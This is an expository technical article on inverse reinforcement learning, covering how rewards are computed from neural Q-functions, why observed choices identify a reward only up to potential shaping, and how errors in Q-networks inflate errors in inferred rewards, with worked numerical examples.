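# Learning rewards through neural state-action value functions

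## State-action values when the reward is known and when it is not

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number it receives after each action. For chess, a designer can easily define the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. There is no obvious formula for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour.

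Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a record of how a competent agent, called the "expert", behaved, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. The largest real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

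Learning with a known reward and learning with an unknown one can both use the state-action value function, or Q-function, which gives the total future reward expected after taking a particular action in a particular state. In large problems, a deep neural network usually approximates this function. When the designer knows the reward, the network learns Q from it. When nobody knows the reward, some researchers use the same equation in reverse to compute a reward from the Q-network. A network that is accurate enough for the first use can be far too inaccurate for the second.

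### Definitions and a small example

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), and transition probabilities for the next state s′ that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, weights a reward t steps from now by γᵗ. The Q-function of a policy, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

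Real experts do not always take the best action, so most work on IRL assumes an agent that also gains from randomness. On top of the reward it receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With a weight of 1 on that bonus (the "temperature"), the best policy is a softmax of the Q-values:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The value of a state to such an agent is the soft value, V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). It lies somewhere between the largest Q-value in the state and that Q-value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The soft Bellman equation ties the Q-function to the reward:

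Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

For a given reward, exactly one bounded Q-function satisfies this equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by showing that each application of the right-hand side multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ. In dynamic discrete choice, a model from economics, the agent always picks the best option, but each option carries a shock that only the agent sees. Kang also proves that, with shocks of a suitable distribution and scale, this model produces the same Q-function, choice probabilities and data as the softmax model, so we cannot tell from a good softmax fit why the choices look random.

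In a small example, an agent in state 1 can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to state 2 for a reward of 0. In state 2, it can turn left for a reward of 2 or right for a reward of 0. Stopping and both turns end the episode in an absorbing state (one that the agent never leaves) with a value of 0, so the Q-values of these three actions equal their rewards. The soft value of state 2 is log(e² + 1) ≈ 2.127, and the agent turns left there with probability 0.88. With γ = 0.9, going on from state 1 has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 2.127 ≈ 1.914, which comes entirely from the value of state 2. Stopping has a Q-value of 1, so the agent goes on with probability 0.71.

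The Q-values, γ and the transitions are also enough to calculate the reward. The reward for going on is 1.914 − 0.9 × 2.127 ≈ 0, which is correct.

### How a network learns Q from a known reward

With few states a computer can keep Q in a table and correct one entry after each step. Large problems need a network that takes in the state and puts out a Q-value for each action. Training then looks like regression. For each observed transition from s to s′, the algorithm forms a label

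y = r(s,a) + γ max_b Q(s′,b)

and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s,a). The maximum appears here because ordinary control has no entropy bonus; the soft version puts V(s′) in its place. What sets this apart from ordinary regression is that the label contains the network's own estimate for the next state. Training one estimate towards another is bootstrapping, and through it an error at s′ becomes an error in the label at s.

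The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari video games in 2015, uses two devices to stabilize this process. The first is a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. The algorithm trains on random draws from the buffer because consecutive steps of one game are too similar to make good training data. The second is a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the Q-values used in the labels. The labels stay fixed between updates to the copy, so the training is a true regression during that time. Later algorithms often make the copy a running average of the main network's weights instead, a practice that *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces to deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method.

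Frozen labels also fix a statistical problem. A transition record shows only one next state, while the Bellman equation averages over all possible next states. Rawat and Rust show that the squared error against single-sample labels equals the squared Bellman error (the gap between the two sides of the equation) plus γ² times the variance of the next state's value. If the labels change with the weights, training can lower the loss by shrinking the differences between the values of possible next states, even when their true values differ. When a separate copy computes the labels, the variance term no longer depends on the weights being trained.

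None of this guarantees that training converges. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, gave the name "deadly triad" to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, meaning data from a different policy than the one whose values the network is learning. An update at one state changes the network's output at others, possibly including the state that supplied the label. An agent that keeps visiting those other states soon corrects the resulting errors, but off-policy data may include them too rarely, and the estimates can then push each other up without limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the root cause is that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

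van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, measured how often value estimates diverge by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They clipped rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size, and any larger estimate had to be wrong. Without a target network, 61 per cent of plain Q-learning runs exceeded this bound at some point. A variant that corrected the upward bias of the maximum but still bootstrapped on the live network exceeded it in 33 per cent of runs, and the variants with target networks did so least often. Estimates frequently rose above a million and then fell back below 100, but none grew without limit. Larger networks were less stable than small ones, which the researchers had not expected. Training was steadier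 when labels summed several observed rewards before bootstrapping.

So for control, at least in games with clipped rewards, the triad is a persistent problem but does not usually make learning fail. How much target networks help depends on the conditions. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in a classic linear counterexample, the delayed copy only slows the divergence. Kang makes a related point about value estimation within reward learning, where a target network steadies the updates but does not change the solution they move toward, which may not be the true value function if the network cannot represent it. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, however, proves that in the linear case a long enough interval between copies guarantees convergence, provided that certain conditions on the update matrices hold. Stable training is also possible without a target network. In *Towards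 Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) analysed, to a first approximation, when an update shrinks errors, and built an algorithm on that analysis that trained stably on simulated robots.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends on-policy learning as the safer choice in practice, but notes that it can also diverge. Following this advice requires an agent that can collect new data.

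### The inverse problem and its maximum-entropy form

In IRL, the data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the demonstrated actions. It ignores where actions lead, and small errors compound once the learner drifts into states the expert never visited. A reward can in principle guide behaviour in those states too.

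The maximum-entropy approach to IRL chooses the reward through a contest between the expert and a learner. In the form that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) use in *IQ-Learn*, the problem is

max over r, min over π: E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first term is the expert's return under the candidate reward r, the second is the learner's return, and H(π) is the learner's discounted entropy. Both returns weight each state-action pair by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits it. The last term, ψ(r), is a penalty that keeps the reward within reasonable bounds. The inner minimisation trains the learner to maximise the sum of its return under r and its entropy. The outer maximisation selects a reward under which the expert still compares well with the learner.

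Without the penalty, the objective can never exceed minus the expert's entropy, because the learner could copy the expert under any reward and the two returns would then cancel. The objective reaches this bound exactly when copying the expert is the learner's best response, that is, when the expert's behaviour is optimal for r in the soft sense. If there were no entropy term, a reward of zero everywhere would make every policy optimal, including the expert's, and the method could stop at that reward.

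Suppose state 2 of the example is a one-step problem, the records show left turns 88 per cent of the time, and the reward for turning right is fixed at 0. A reward of 0 for turning left then scores −0.69. A reward of 2 scores −0.37, which is minus the entropy of the expert's choices, and a reward of 4 drops to −0.49 because it predicts left turns too often. But rewards of 7 for left and 5 for right would score exactly as well as 2 and 0.

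Implementing the formula as written requires two nested loops, because each change to the reward in the outer loop requires a new round of reinforcement learning in the inner loop. Practical methods shorten the inner loop and train a reward network and a policy network against each other. Garg and colleagues describe this training as unstable and sensitive to small implementation details.

This is where the Q-function becomes attractive. The softmax formula already gives the learner's best policy once Q is known, so the inner loop has a closed-form answer. The soft Bellman equation, solved for the reward, gives the other half:

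r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

This rearrangement is the inverse soft Bellman operator, and it assigns exactly one reward to every Q-function. A single network can therefore represent both a policy and an implicit reward, which is a reward without its own network. Searching over rewards and policies becomes searching over Q-functions, and many of the techniques of deep Q-learning seem ready to use.

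### What changes without a reward

In deep Q-learning, the observed reward is the only part of each label that the network did not produce. When the reward is unknown, the Bellman equation no longer constrains Q, because every Q-function satisfies the equation exactly for the reward obtained by rearranging it. A Bellman error of zero is then no evidence that Q is correct, since the reward can be chosen to remove any discrepancy. The constraints on Q have to come from the expert's choices and from assumptions about the reward.

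IRL also has more limited data, often a fixed log of the expert's own transitions. A controller, by contrast, will eventually try an action it overrates, receive a lower reward than expected and revise its estimate. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In theory, a softmax expert occasionally takes every action, but a finite log may contain no examples of the poor ones, and V(s′) sums over all actions. When the log is fixed, no later experience corrects an inflated Q-value for an action the expert never took in s′. That inflated value raises V(s′) and so lowers the computed reward of whatever action led there.

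The third difference is in which properties of the Q-values must be correct. A controller that picks the best action needs only their ranking within each state, and a softmax policy needs only their differences within each state. Computing a reward from Q requires comparing values in different states, so the levels of the Q-values must also be consistent across states.

Return to the example and add 5 to both Q-values in state 2. The agent still turns left with probability 0.88, because the factor e⁵ cancels from the softmax. The computed rewards for the two turns rise from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5. Going on from state 1, which truly pays 0, now appears to pay 1.914 − 0.9 × 7.127 ≈ −4.5. An offset of five million would have left the choice probabilities in state 2 just as they were. (The altered reward is an instance of potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy.)

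Small errors in the Q-values can cause large errors in the computed reward when γ is close to 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Discounted sums of reward can then reach 100, and the entropy bonus can add to this without changing the order of magnitude. If a network gets every Q-value right to within 1, its error is about one per cent. Kang proves that the error in a state's soft value never exceeds the largest error among the Q-values there, so V(s′) is also right to within 1. The computed reward is Q(s, a) − 0.99V(s′), so its error can reach 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. An action with a true reward of 0 could therefore be assigned a reward of 1.99, almost twice the maximum.

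How bad things get depends on the pattern of the errors as much as on their size:

| Error in the Q-network | Effect on the softmax policy | Error in the computed reward (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Every Q-value is 1 too high | None | 0.01 everywhere |
| All actions in one state are 1 too high | None | 1 for actions taken in that state; −0.99 for an action in another state that leads there with certainty |
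| One action is 1 too high, and all actions in the state it leads to are 1 too low | The odds of that action rise by a factor of 2.7 | 1.99 for that action |

The figure of 1.99 is a worst case. A network that generalises smoothly will tend to make similar errors in neighbouring states, and these largely cancel. But if Q(s,a) and V(s′) had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the computed reward would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is still more than the entire range.

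If the error in Q is a given fraction of the largest possible discounted reward, the resulting error in the reward can be (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as large a fraction of the reward's range. This multiplier is 3 at γ = 0.5, 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. Subtraction is therefore most sensitive to errors in Q on tasks with long horizons, where inferring a reward would be most useful.

People working on control have had little reason to worry about this. Rawat and Rust observe that adding a constant C to the true value function produces a Bellman error of only (1 − γ)C, so the training error can be small even when the level of the values is badly wrong. They regard this as tolerable when the goal is a policy, since the shift doesn't change the policy, and they cite work by Nguyen (2025) in which deliberately discarding the level gives more accurate policies. A single constant is also nearly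 harmless to a reward computed from the values. Offsets that vary from state to state are more dangerous, and they can be present even when the policy is good.

The method in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) first calibrates the state offsets, using the known value of zero at an absorbing state. It then computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each transition, clips the result to a fixed range, standardises it, and trains a separate reward network on it. Clipping limits the effect of extreme values on the reward network, but it does not distinguish an error of 0.8 from a true reward of 0.8. When γ is 0.99, a Q-network accurate to one per cent can easily produce an error of that size.

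## What observed choices reveal about the reward

Collecting more demonstrations does not determine the state offsets. Even if an analyst knew the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's exact choice probabilities in every state, many different rewards would still fit perfectly. These rewards share a simple form, and it helps to work out which further assumption or observation would identify the true one.

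### What an 80/20 choice reveals

Suppose an expert in some state takes action a 80 per cent of the time and action b 20 per cent. In the softmax model the ratio of the two probabilities equals exp(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)), so

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The state offset remains unknown, as in the earlier example.

Even the difference of 1.39 depends on how we model the expert. At a temperature of 2, the same split would imply a difference of 2.77, and an expert with no entropy bonus would reveal only which action was best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model of this kind, and that no simple model can fully capture how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. The results below assume the softmax model is correct.

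With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one missing per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that the missing numbers are the soft values. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

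r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

They prove that any function of the state can replace V here. Each choice of function gives exactly one reward, and the observed policy is optimal for that reward.

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward r = log π, which fits the expert perfectly and contains no information beyond the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that maximum-entropy IRL over rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. In the earlier example of an agent that can stop for 1 or go on for 0, this reward is −1.25 for stopping and −0.34 for going on. It ranks the two actions in the wrong order because it counts the reward the agent expects later as if going on gave it immediately.

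### Potential shaping and its converse

Take any function Φ of the state, the "potential", and define a new reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

Kang proves that the policy stays the same by starting from a guess, Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding one number to all the Q-values in a state adds that number to its soft value, so Ṽ = V + Φ. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃ is then

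r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] + γ E[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

which is Q̃ again. Only one bounded function can satisfy the equation, so Q̃ is the Q-function of the new reward. Its softmax gives the old policy, because the factor exp Φ(s) cancels. The potential is therefore the same thing as the state offset of a Q-network.

The converse takes one more line. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy under the same transitions and discount factor, the formula for r in terms of log π holds for both. Subtracting one from the other removes log π and leaves

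r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where Φ = V₁ − V₂

When the expert visits every state, its choices determine the reward up to potential shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues for the entropy-regularised version.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where Φ equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Observed behaviour can therefore determine the reward at best up to an added constant. In a task that ends, the absorbing state must receive the constant too, because adding it only to the steps before the end would reward or penalise the agent for taking longer.

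Observed choices also do not constrain the reward on state-action pairs the expert never visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in finite-horizon problems, two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits with probability zero. For a softmax expert with finitely many actions, these pairs occur only in states it cannot reach.

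### Two rewards for one policy

Consider two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. In each room the agent can stay or go to the other room. Staying pays 1, going pays 0, and γ = 0.9. The rooms are alike, so both have the same soft value, which satisfies V = log(e + 1) + 0.9V. The solution is about 13.13. The Q-value of staying exceeds that of going by 1, and the agent stays 73 per cent of the time. Now shape the reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

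| Room and action | Next room | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original Q | Shaped Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | A | 1 | 1 | 12.82 | 12.82 |
| A, go | B | 0 | −9 | 11.82 | 11.82 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 2 | 12.82 | 22.82 |
| B, go | A | 0 | 10 | 11.82 | 21.82 |

The gap between the two Q-values is 1 in every room under both rewards, so the policies are identical. Under the shaped reward, the agent stays in B 73 per cent of the time, even though leaving gives a reward of 10 and staying only 2, because it would lose 9 when it returned. Taken at face value, the shaped reward would wrongly suggest that the agent strongly prefers to leave B.

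If the door is then locked, choosing "go" leaves the agent in the same room. Both actions now lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. Under the original reward, the agent still chooses "stay" 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward, it chooses "stay" with probability 0.99995 in room A and 0.0003 in room B. In B, it repeatedly tries the locked door and receives a reward of 10 each time.

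The problem is that the shaped reward contains the old transitions. The term γ E[Φ(s′)] averages over next states as they were when the door still opened. If we recomputed that term for the locked door, shaping would add 0.1 × Φ(B) = 1 to both actions in B, which wouldn't change their ranking. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that shaping preserves an ordinary agent's optimal policies in every environment if it depends on the next state the agent actually reaches. This guarantee doesn't cover a reward stored as a table or network over (s,a), because such a reward has already been averaged over the next state.

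Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a change of policy alters the decision rules that an econometric model has fitted. Cao and colleagues cite this critique as the reason to look for the specific reward an agent faces and not just one that reproduces its behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that wants to predict how its customers will act in a different economic climate.

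### Fixing the reward of one action

The usual remedy in economics is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows in every state. Kang illustrates it with Rust's 1987 model, in which a manager repeatedly decides whether to keep running a bus engine or replace it. The records show when the manager replaced an engine, but not what it cost to run an old one. Kang uses replacement as the anchor because the analyst can look up the price of a new engine.

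Write a* for the anchor action and k(s) for its reward. (Kang sets k to zero, but any known value works.) The proof that the whole reward now follows from the policy, the transitions and γ goes like this:

1. The softmax gives all differences from the anchor: Q(s,a) − Q(s,a*) = log π(a|s) − log π(a*|s). Only Q(s,a*) is still missing in each state.
2. The softmax also gives Q(s,a*) = V(s) + log π(a*|s), while the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s,a*) = k(s) + γ E[V(s′)], with the average taken over next states after the anchor action. Equating the two gives V(s) = k(s) − log π(a*|s) + γ E[V(s′)]. No unknown reward appears in this equation, and it has exactly one bounded solution for the same reason as the soft Bellman equation.
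3. With V in hand, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action, and r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)].

For example, suppose engines are either good or worn, a replacement costs 3 and always supplies a good engine, and running any engine leaves it worn. The manager replaces good engines 5 per cent of the time and worn ones 50 per cent, and γ is 0.9. For a good engine, step 2 gives V = −3 + 2.996 + 0.9V, so V is about −0.04. For a worn engine, it gives V = −3 + 0.69 + 0.9 × (−0.04) ≈ −2.35. Step 3 then gives a reward of about 2.02 for running a good engine and about −0.93 for running a worn one.

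Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences over state-action pairs. That is fair as long as the environment doesn't change. But every choice of k fits the records equally well, so they can't be used to detect a wrong anchor. If replacement costs 5 in both states instead of 3, all rewards shift by −2, which is harmless. An error that differs between states can distort the reward even in a state where the anchor is correct. For example, if replacing a worn engine costs 4 because worn buses need towing, while replacing a good one still costs 3, the same records imply a reward of 2.92 for running a good engine, not 2.02.

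The two anchors also lead to different forecasts. If the company switched to engines that never wear out, the manager would replace a good engine 0.7 per cent of the time under the first reward and 0.3 per cent under the second. Choosing an anchor therefore requires knowing, from outside the data, how the reward of one action varies across all states. That is plausible when the reward can be read from an invoice, but much less so for a robot arm or a driver. Some neural estimators rely on the same assumption.

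### Watching the expert in a second environment

An analyst who has no anchor might be able to observe the same preferences under different conditions. If two experts share a reward but face different transitions or discount factors, then for every state and action

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[V₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[V₂(s′)]

Both sides of each equation equal the shared reward, which gives nk equations in only 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments are "value-distinguishing". In terms of shaping, no non-constant potential in one environment may change the reward in exactly the same way as a non-constant potential in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same condition from shaping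 theory. If such a pair of potentials exists, at least two rewards fit everything the analyst has seen.

The two rooms satisfy the condition if we watch the agent both before and after the door is locked. With the door locked, shaping changes the rewards of both actions in a room equally. With it open, shaping changes the gap between the rewards for going and staying in room A by 0.9 × (Φ(B) − Φ(A)). A change that fits both records therefore requires Φ(A) = Φ(B), so it can only add the same constant to every reward. Comparing an agent that discounts at 0.9 with one that discounts at 0.5 would also work here, without locking the door. But if actions did not affect the next state in either environment, changing the transitions or the discount factor would not help.

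In practice, the environments have to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues note that the system of equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies and transitions do not cause large errors in the solution. A door that sticks one time in a thousand is enough of a difference in theory, but sampling noise would hide its effect on behaviour.

The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings and that the expert has fully adapted to each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two different experts who optimise a common reward, which is a strong assumption for people. Assuming a shared reward has a clear advantage over using an anchor because the data can contradict it. With more equations than unknowns, there may be no reward that fits both records.

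### Restricting the form of the reward

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The rewards of two actions in the same state then cancel, and the choice probabilities compare future values directly:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ (E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,b])

Whether these comparisons connect all the states depends on the dynamics. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent could reach either one in one step from the same state. When transitions are deterministic, choices determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states. The same holds for random transitions if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

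Observed choices can't fully identify the reward when an agent strictly alternates between two sets of states. Suppose an agent works in one set by day and the other by night, never chooses when to switch, and has a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 from every night-time reward doesn't change its behaviour, because each daytime bonus cancels the discounted penalty of the following night. No amount of data on its choices would therefore distinguish the original rewards from the altered ones.

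The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false, and sometimes the data show it. In the two-room example, the agent stays where it is 73 per cent of the time in either room. Under a state-only reward, its choices in A would imply that A's value is higher by 1/0.9, while its choices in B would imply that B's is higher by the same amount. No state-only reward fits both, because the agent prefers the action of staying, whichever room it is in. Effort, fuel and tolls are also costs of actions, so the restriction excludes much of what real agents care about. The restriction matters for neural methods because adversarial IRL relies on it to separate the reward from the shaping.

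A milder restriction is to require the reward to be a weighted sum of a few fixed features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the choices then determine the weights if and only if no combination of the features amounts to shaping on the state-action pairs that the expert visits. When this condition holds, the squared error of the estimated weights, measured in a suitable norm, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. In the two-room example, if the reward has one weight for staying and one for being in B, no shaping fits that form, so the choices determine both weights. A large reward network can represent almost any potential, so its form does little to rule out shaping.

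### Deterministic problems with a deadline

Kim and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion than the degrees-of-freedom argument suggests. They study problems with a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time. If transitions are deterministic, the probability that a maximum-entropy expert follows a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of that trajectory's total reward. Comparing how often the expert follows two trajectories from the same starting state therefore gives the difference between their total rewards.

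Recovering the rewards of single actions from totals requires enough different trajectories. To find when there are enough, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow to every pair that can follow it. They prove that, when every point can be reached from every other, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent in place is enough to make such a graph aperiodic. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer the preferences of mice in a maze to design the maze so that a mouse can stand still.

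This is consistent with the shaping theorem because behaviour near a deadline contains extra information. On the last step there is no future, so the odds of two actions depend only on their immediate rewards. The two rewards for the rooms, which no infinite record could tell apart, therefore predict different choices on that step. In room B, the agent stays 73 per cent of the time under the original reward and leaves 99.97 per cent of the time under the shaped one. One step earlier, the agent's choices also depend on the difference between the two rooms' final-step values, which is enough to fix the offset between them.

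Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any known reward at the end. They require both that every state be reachable at a common time and that different action sequences lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits. Some condition of this kind is necessary. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The expert has no reason to prefer any action, so it behaves as it would if all states had the same reward.

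This approach requires the expert to know the deadline and plan for it, and the analyst to know the value at the end of the episode. The analyst also needs many complete episodes, because the policy changes from one step to the next and must be estimated separately at each step. Much of the data for robots and driving has no such deadline.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate describe the reward as only "partially identifiable" from a policy. Whether that is a problem depends on what the reward is for. Shaping changes the discounted return of a trajectory by Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because the later terms cancel in pairs:

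Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = Φ(s₀)

The expected return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount. A reward with the wrong potential will still train an agent to imitate the expert in the original environment and rank other policies there correctly. We can also use it to predict how the expert will respond to some changes. If a city introduces a known toll on one road, we can subtract the toll from both this reward and the true one, and the results will still differ only by shaping. The two rewards give the same prediction as long as the roads and the driver's discount factor stay the same.

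Closing a road is different because it changes the transitions, just as locking the door did. The ambiguity also prevents the analyst from reading the reward directly, for instance to learn whether a driver dislikes a junction or only where it leads. In both cases the analyst needs one of the additional assumptions or observations above, and the answer will be only as reliable as the one the analyst uses.

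### Comparing two rewards

Researchers often test a method on a problem with a known reward and report how closely the learned reward correlates with it. Shaping makes this correlation hard to interpret. The original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.07 across the four state-action pairs of the two rooms, although they produce identical behaviour.

Two rewards can also be highly correlated yet produce opposite preferences. Suppose an agent prefers going, with a reward of 1 for going and 0 for staying. Shaping its reward with the same potential as before gives the four values 0, −8, 1 and 11. Their correlation with the earlier shaped reward (1, −9, 2 and 10) is 0.99, yet this agent goes 73 per cent of the time and the earlier one stays 73 per cent of the time. The correlation is high because the potential shared by the two rewards is much larger than the differences that determine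 behaviour.

A better comparison first converts each reward into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. One such form is the advantage of each action under a fixed reference policy. If that policy picks each action half the time, and we ignore entropy, staying has an advantage of 0.5 and going has an advantage of −0.5 in both rooms. These values are the same for the original reward and its shaped version, so their correlation is now 1. For the agent that prefers going, all four signs flip and the correlation is −1.

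Two published distances, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), follow this recipe. EPIC removes shaping from rewards defined on transitions (s,a,s′) and does not need the transition probabilities. STARC distances use the transition probabilities of a particular environment, which are needed when rewards are defined on (s,a), as in the table. Both also ignore the scale of the reward. This suits an agent that always takes the best action, but not a softmax agent at a fixed temperature, whose choices depend on scale. For example, doubling the original reward in the two rooms would make the softmax agent stay 88 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent.

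Two rewards with a distance of zero in one environment can have a nonzero distance in another. If we recompute the advantages of the original and shaped rewards with the door locked, their correlation drops from 1 to 0.11. If a reward has to work under new dynamics, we should either compute the distance under those dynamics or compare the rewards directly after removing only a constant.

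## Value networks trained beside a separate reward network

Many methods train a separate model of the reward and use the Q-function only to predict how an agent with that reward would behave. The value network can then be trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, because there is always a current candidate reward to learn from. This takes more computation, but *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) argues that it is worthwhile because nobody can predict behaviour under new dynamics without an accurate reward.

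### The nested design

The economist John Rust introduced the nested fixed-point algorithm in 1987 for the bus-engine problem. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose a reward r_θ, where θ stands for the adjustable parameters.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the Q-function of that reward.
3. Take the softmax of Q and add up the log probabilities it gives to the expert's recorded actions.
4. Change θ to increase that sum.

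In the earlier example, the agent can stop for a reward of 1 or go on to a second state and turn left or right. If only the reward for turning left is unknown, a guess of 1 gives the second state a soft value of 1.31, so the model predicts that the agent goes on with probability 0.55 and then turns left with probability 0.73. A guess of 2 reproduces the expert's probabilities, which are 0.71 and 0.88. Solving for Q makes the choice in state 1 count as evidence about a reward that the agent collects only in state 2.

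Kang considers this procedure statistically right but computationally demanding, because each inner solution has to cover every state. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional state space has a trillion grid points. Each solution also requires the transition probabilities.

A neural network can replace the grid, and an algorithm need not finish the inner problem before it changes the reward. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, alternate a single policy update with a single reward update. The reward update has a simple form. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the values of later states cancel on average when we add up the discounted log probabilities along the expert's path. What remains is the expert's discounted return minus the soft value of the starting state, and its gradient is

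∇L = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)] − E_π[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ)]

The update raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the learner does. In the example, it compares discounted numbers of left turns. The expert makes 0.57 on average and a learner with the guess of 1 makes 0.36, so the update raises the guess.

### How an error in Q reaches the reward

The Q-network affects this gradient only through the learner's policy π, but its errors still bias the reward estimate. Suppose the network overestimates the value of state 2 by 1. Even at the correct reward of 2, the learner goes on with probability 0.86 and makes 0.68 discounted left turns, more than the expert. The gradient there is therefore negative, and the reward estimate settles near 1.36.

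With one free parameter, the fitted model would turn left too rarely, and an analyst might notice. A flexible reward network could instead assign a reward of −0.9 to going on, which would exactly offset the inflated value. The model would then match the expert perfectly, and the error would not show up in the likelihood.

The inverse soft Bellman operator would also compute −0.9 if V(s′) were too high by 1, so a separate reward network does not by itself prevent this error. Its advantage is that the inner problem has a given reward, so the Bellman error measures how inconsistent the value estimates are with that reward, and further training can reduce it.

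Zeng and colleagues assume that at every step the estimated Q-values are within ε of the true ones for the current policy and reward. They prove that, over K iterations with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor proportional to ε that more iterations don't remove. The constants can be large. Chaining the inequalities in their proof shows that, even with the reward held fixed, the soft Q-function of the learner's policy may differ from the optimal one by up to 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 times ε at γ = 0.99. This worst-case gap comes from the same long horizons that make subtraction fragile.

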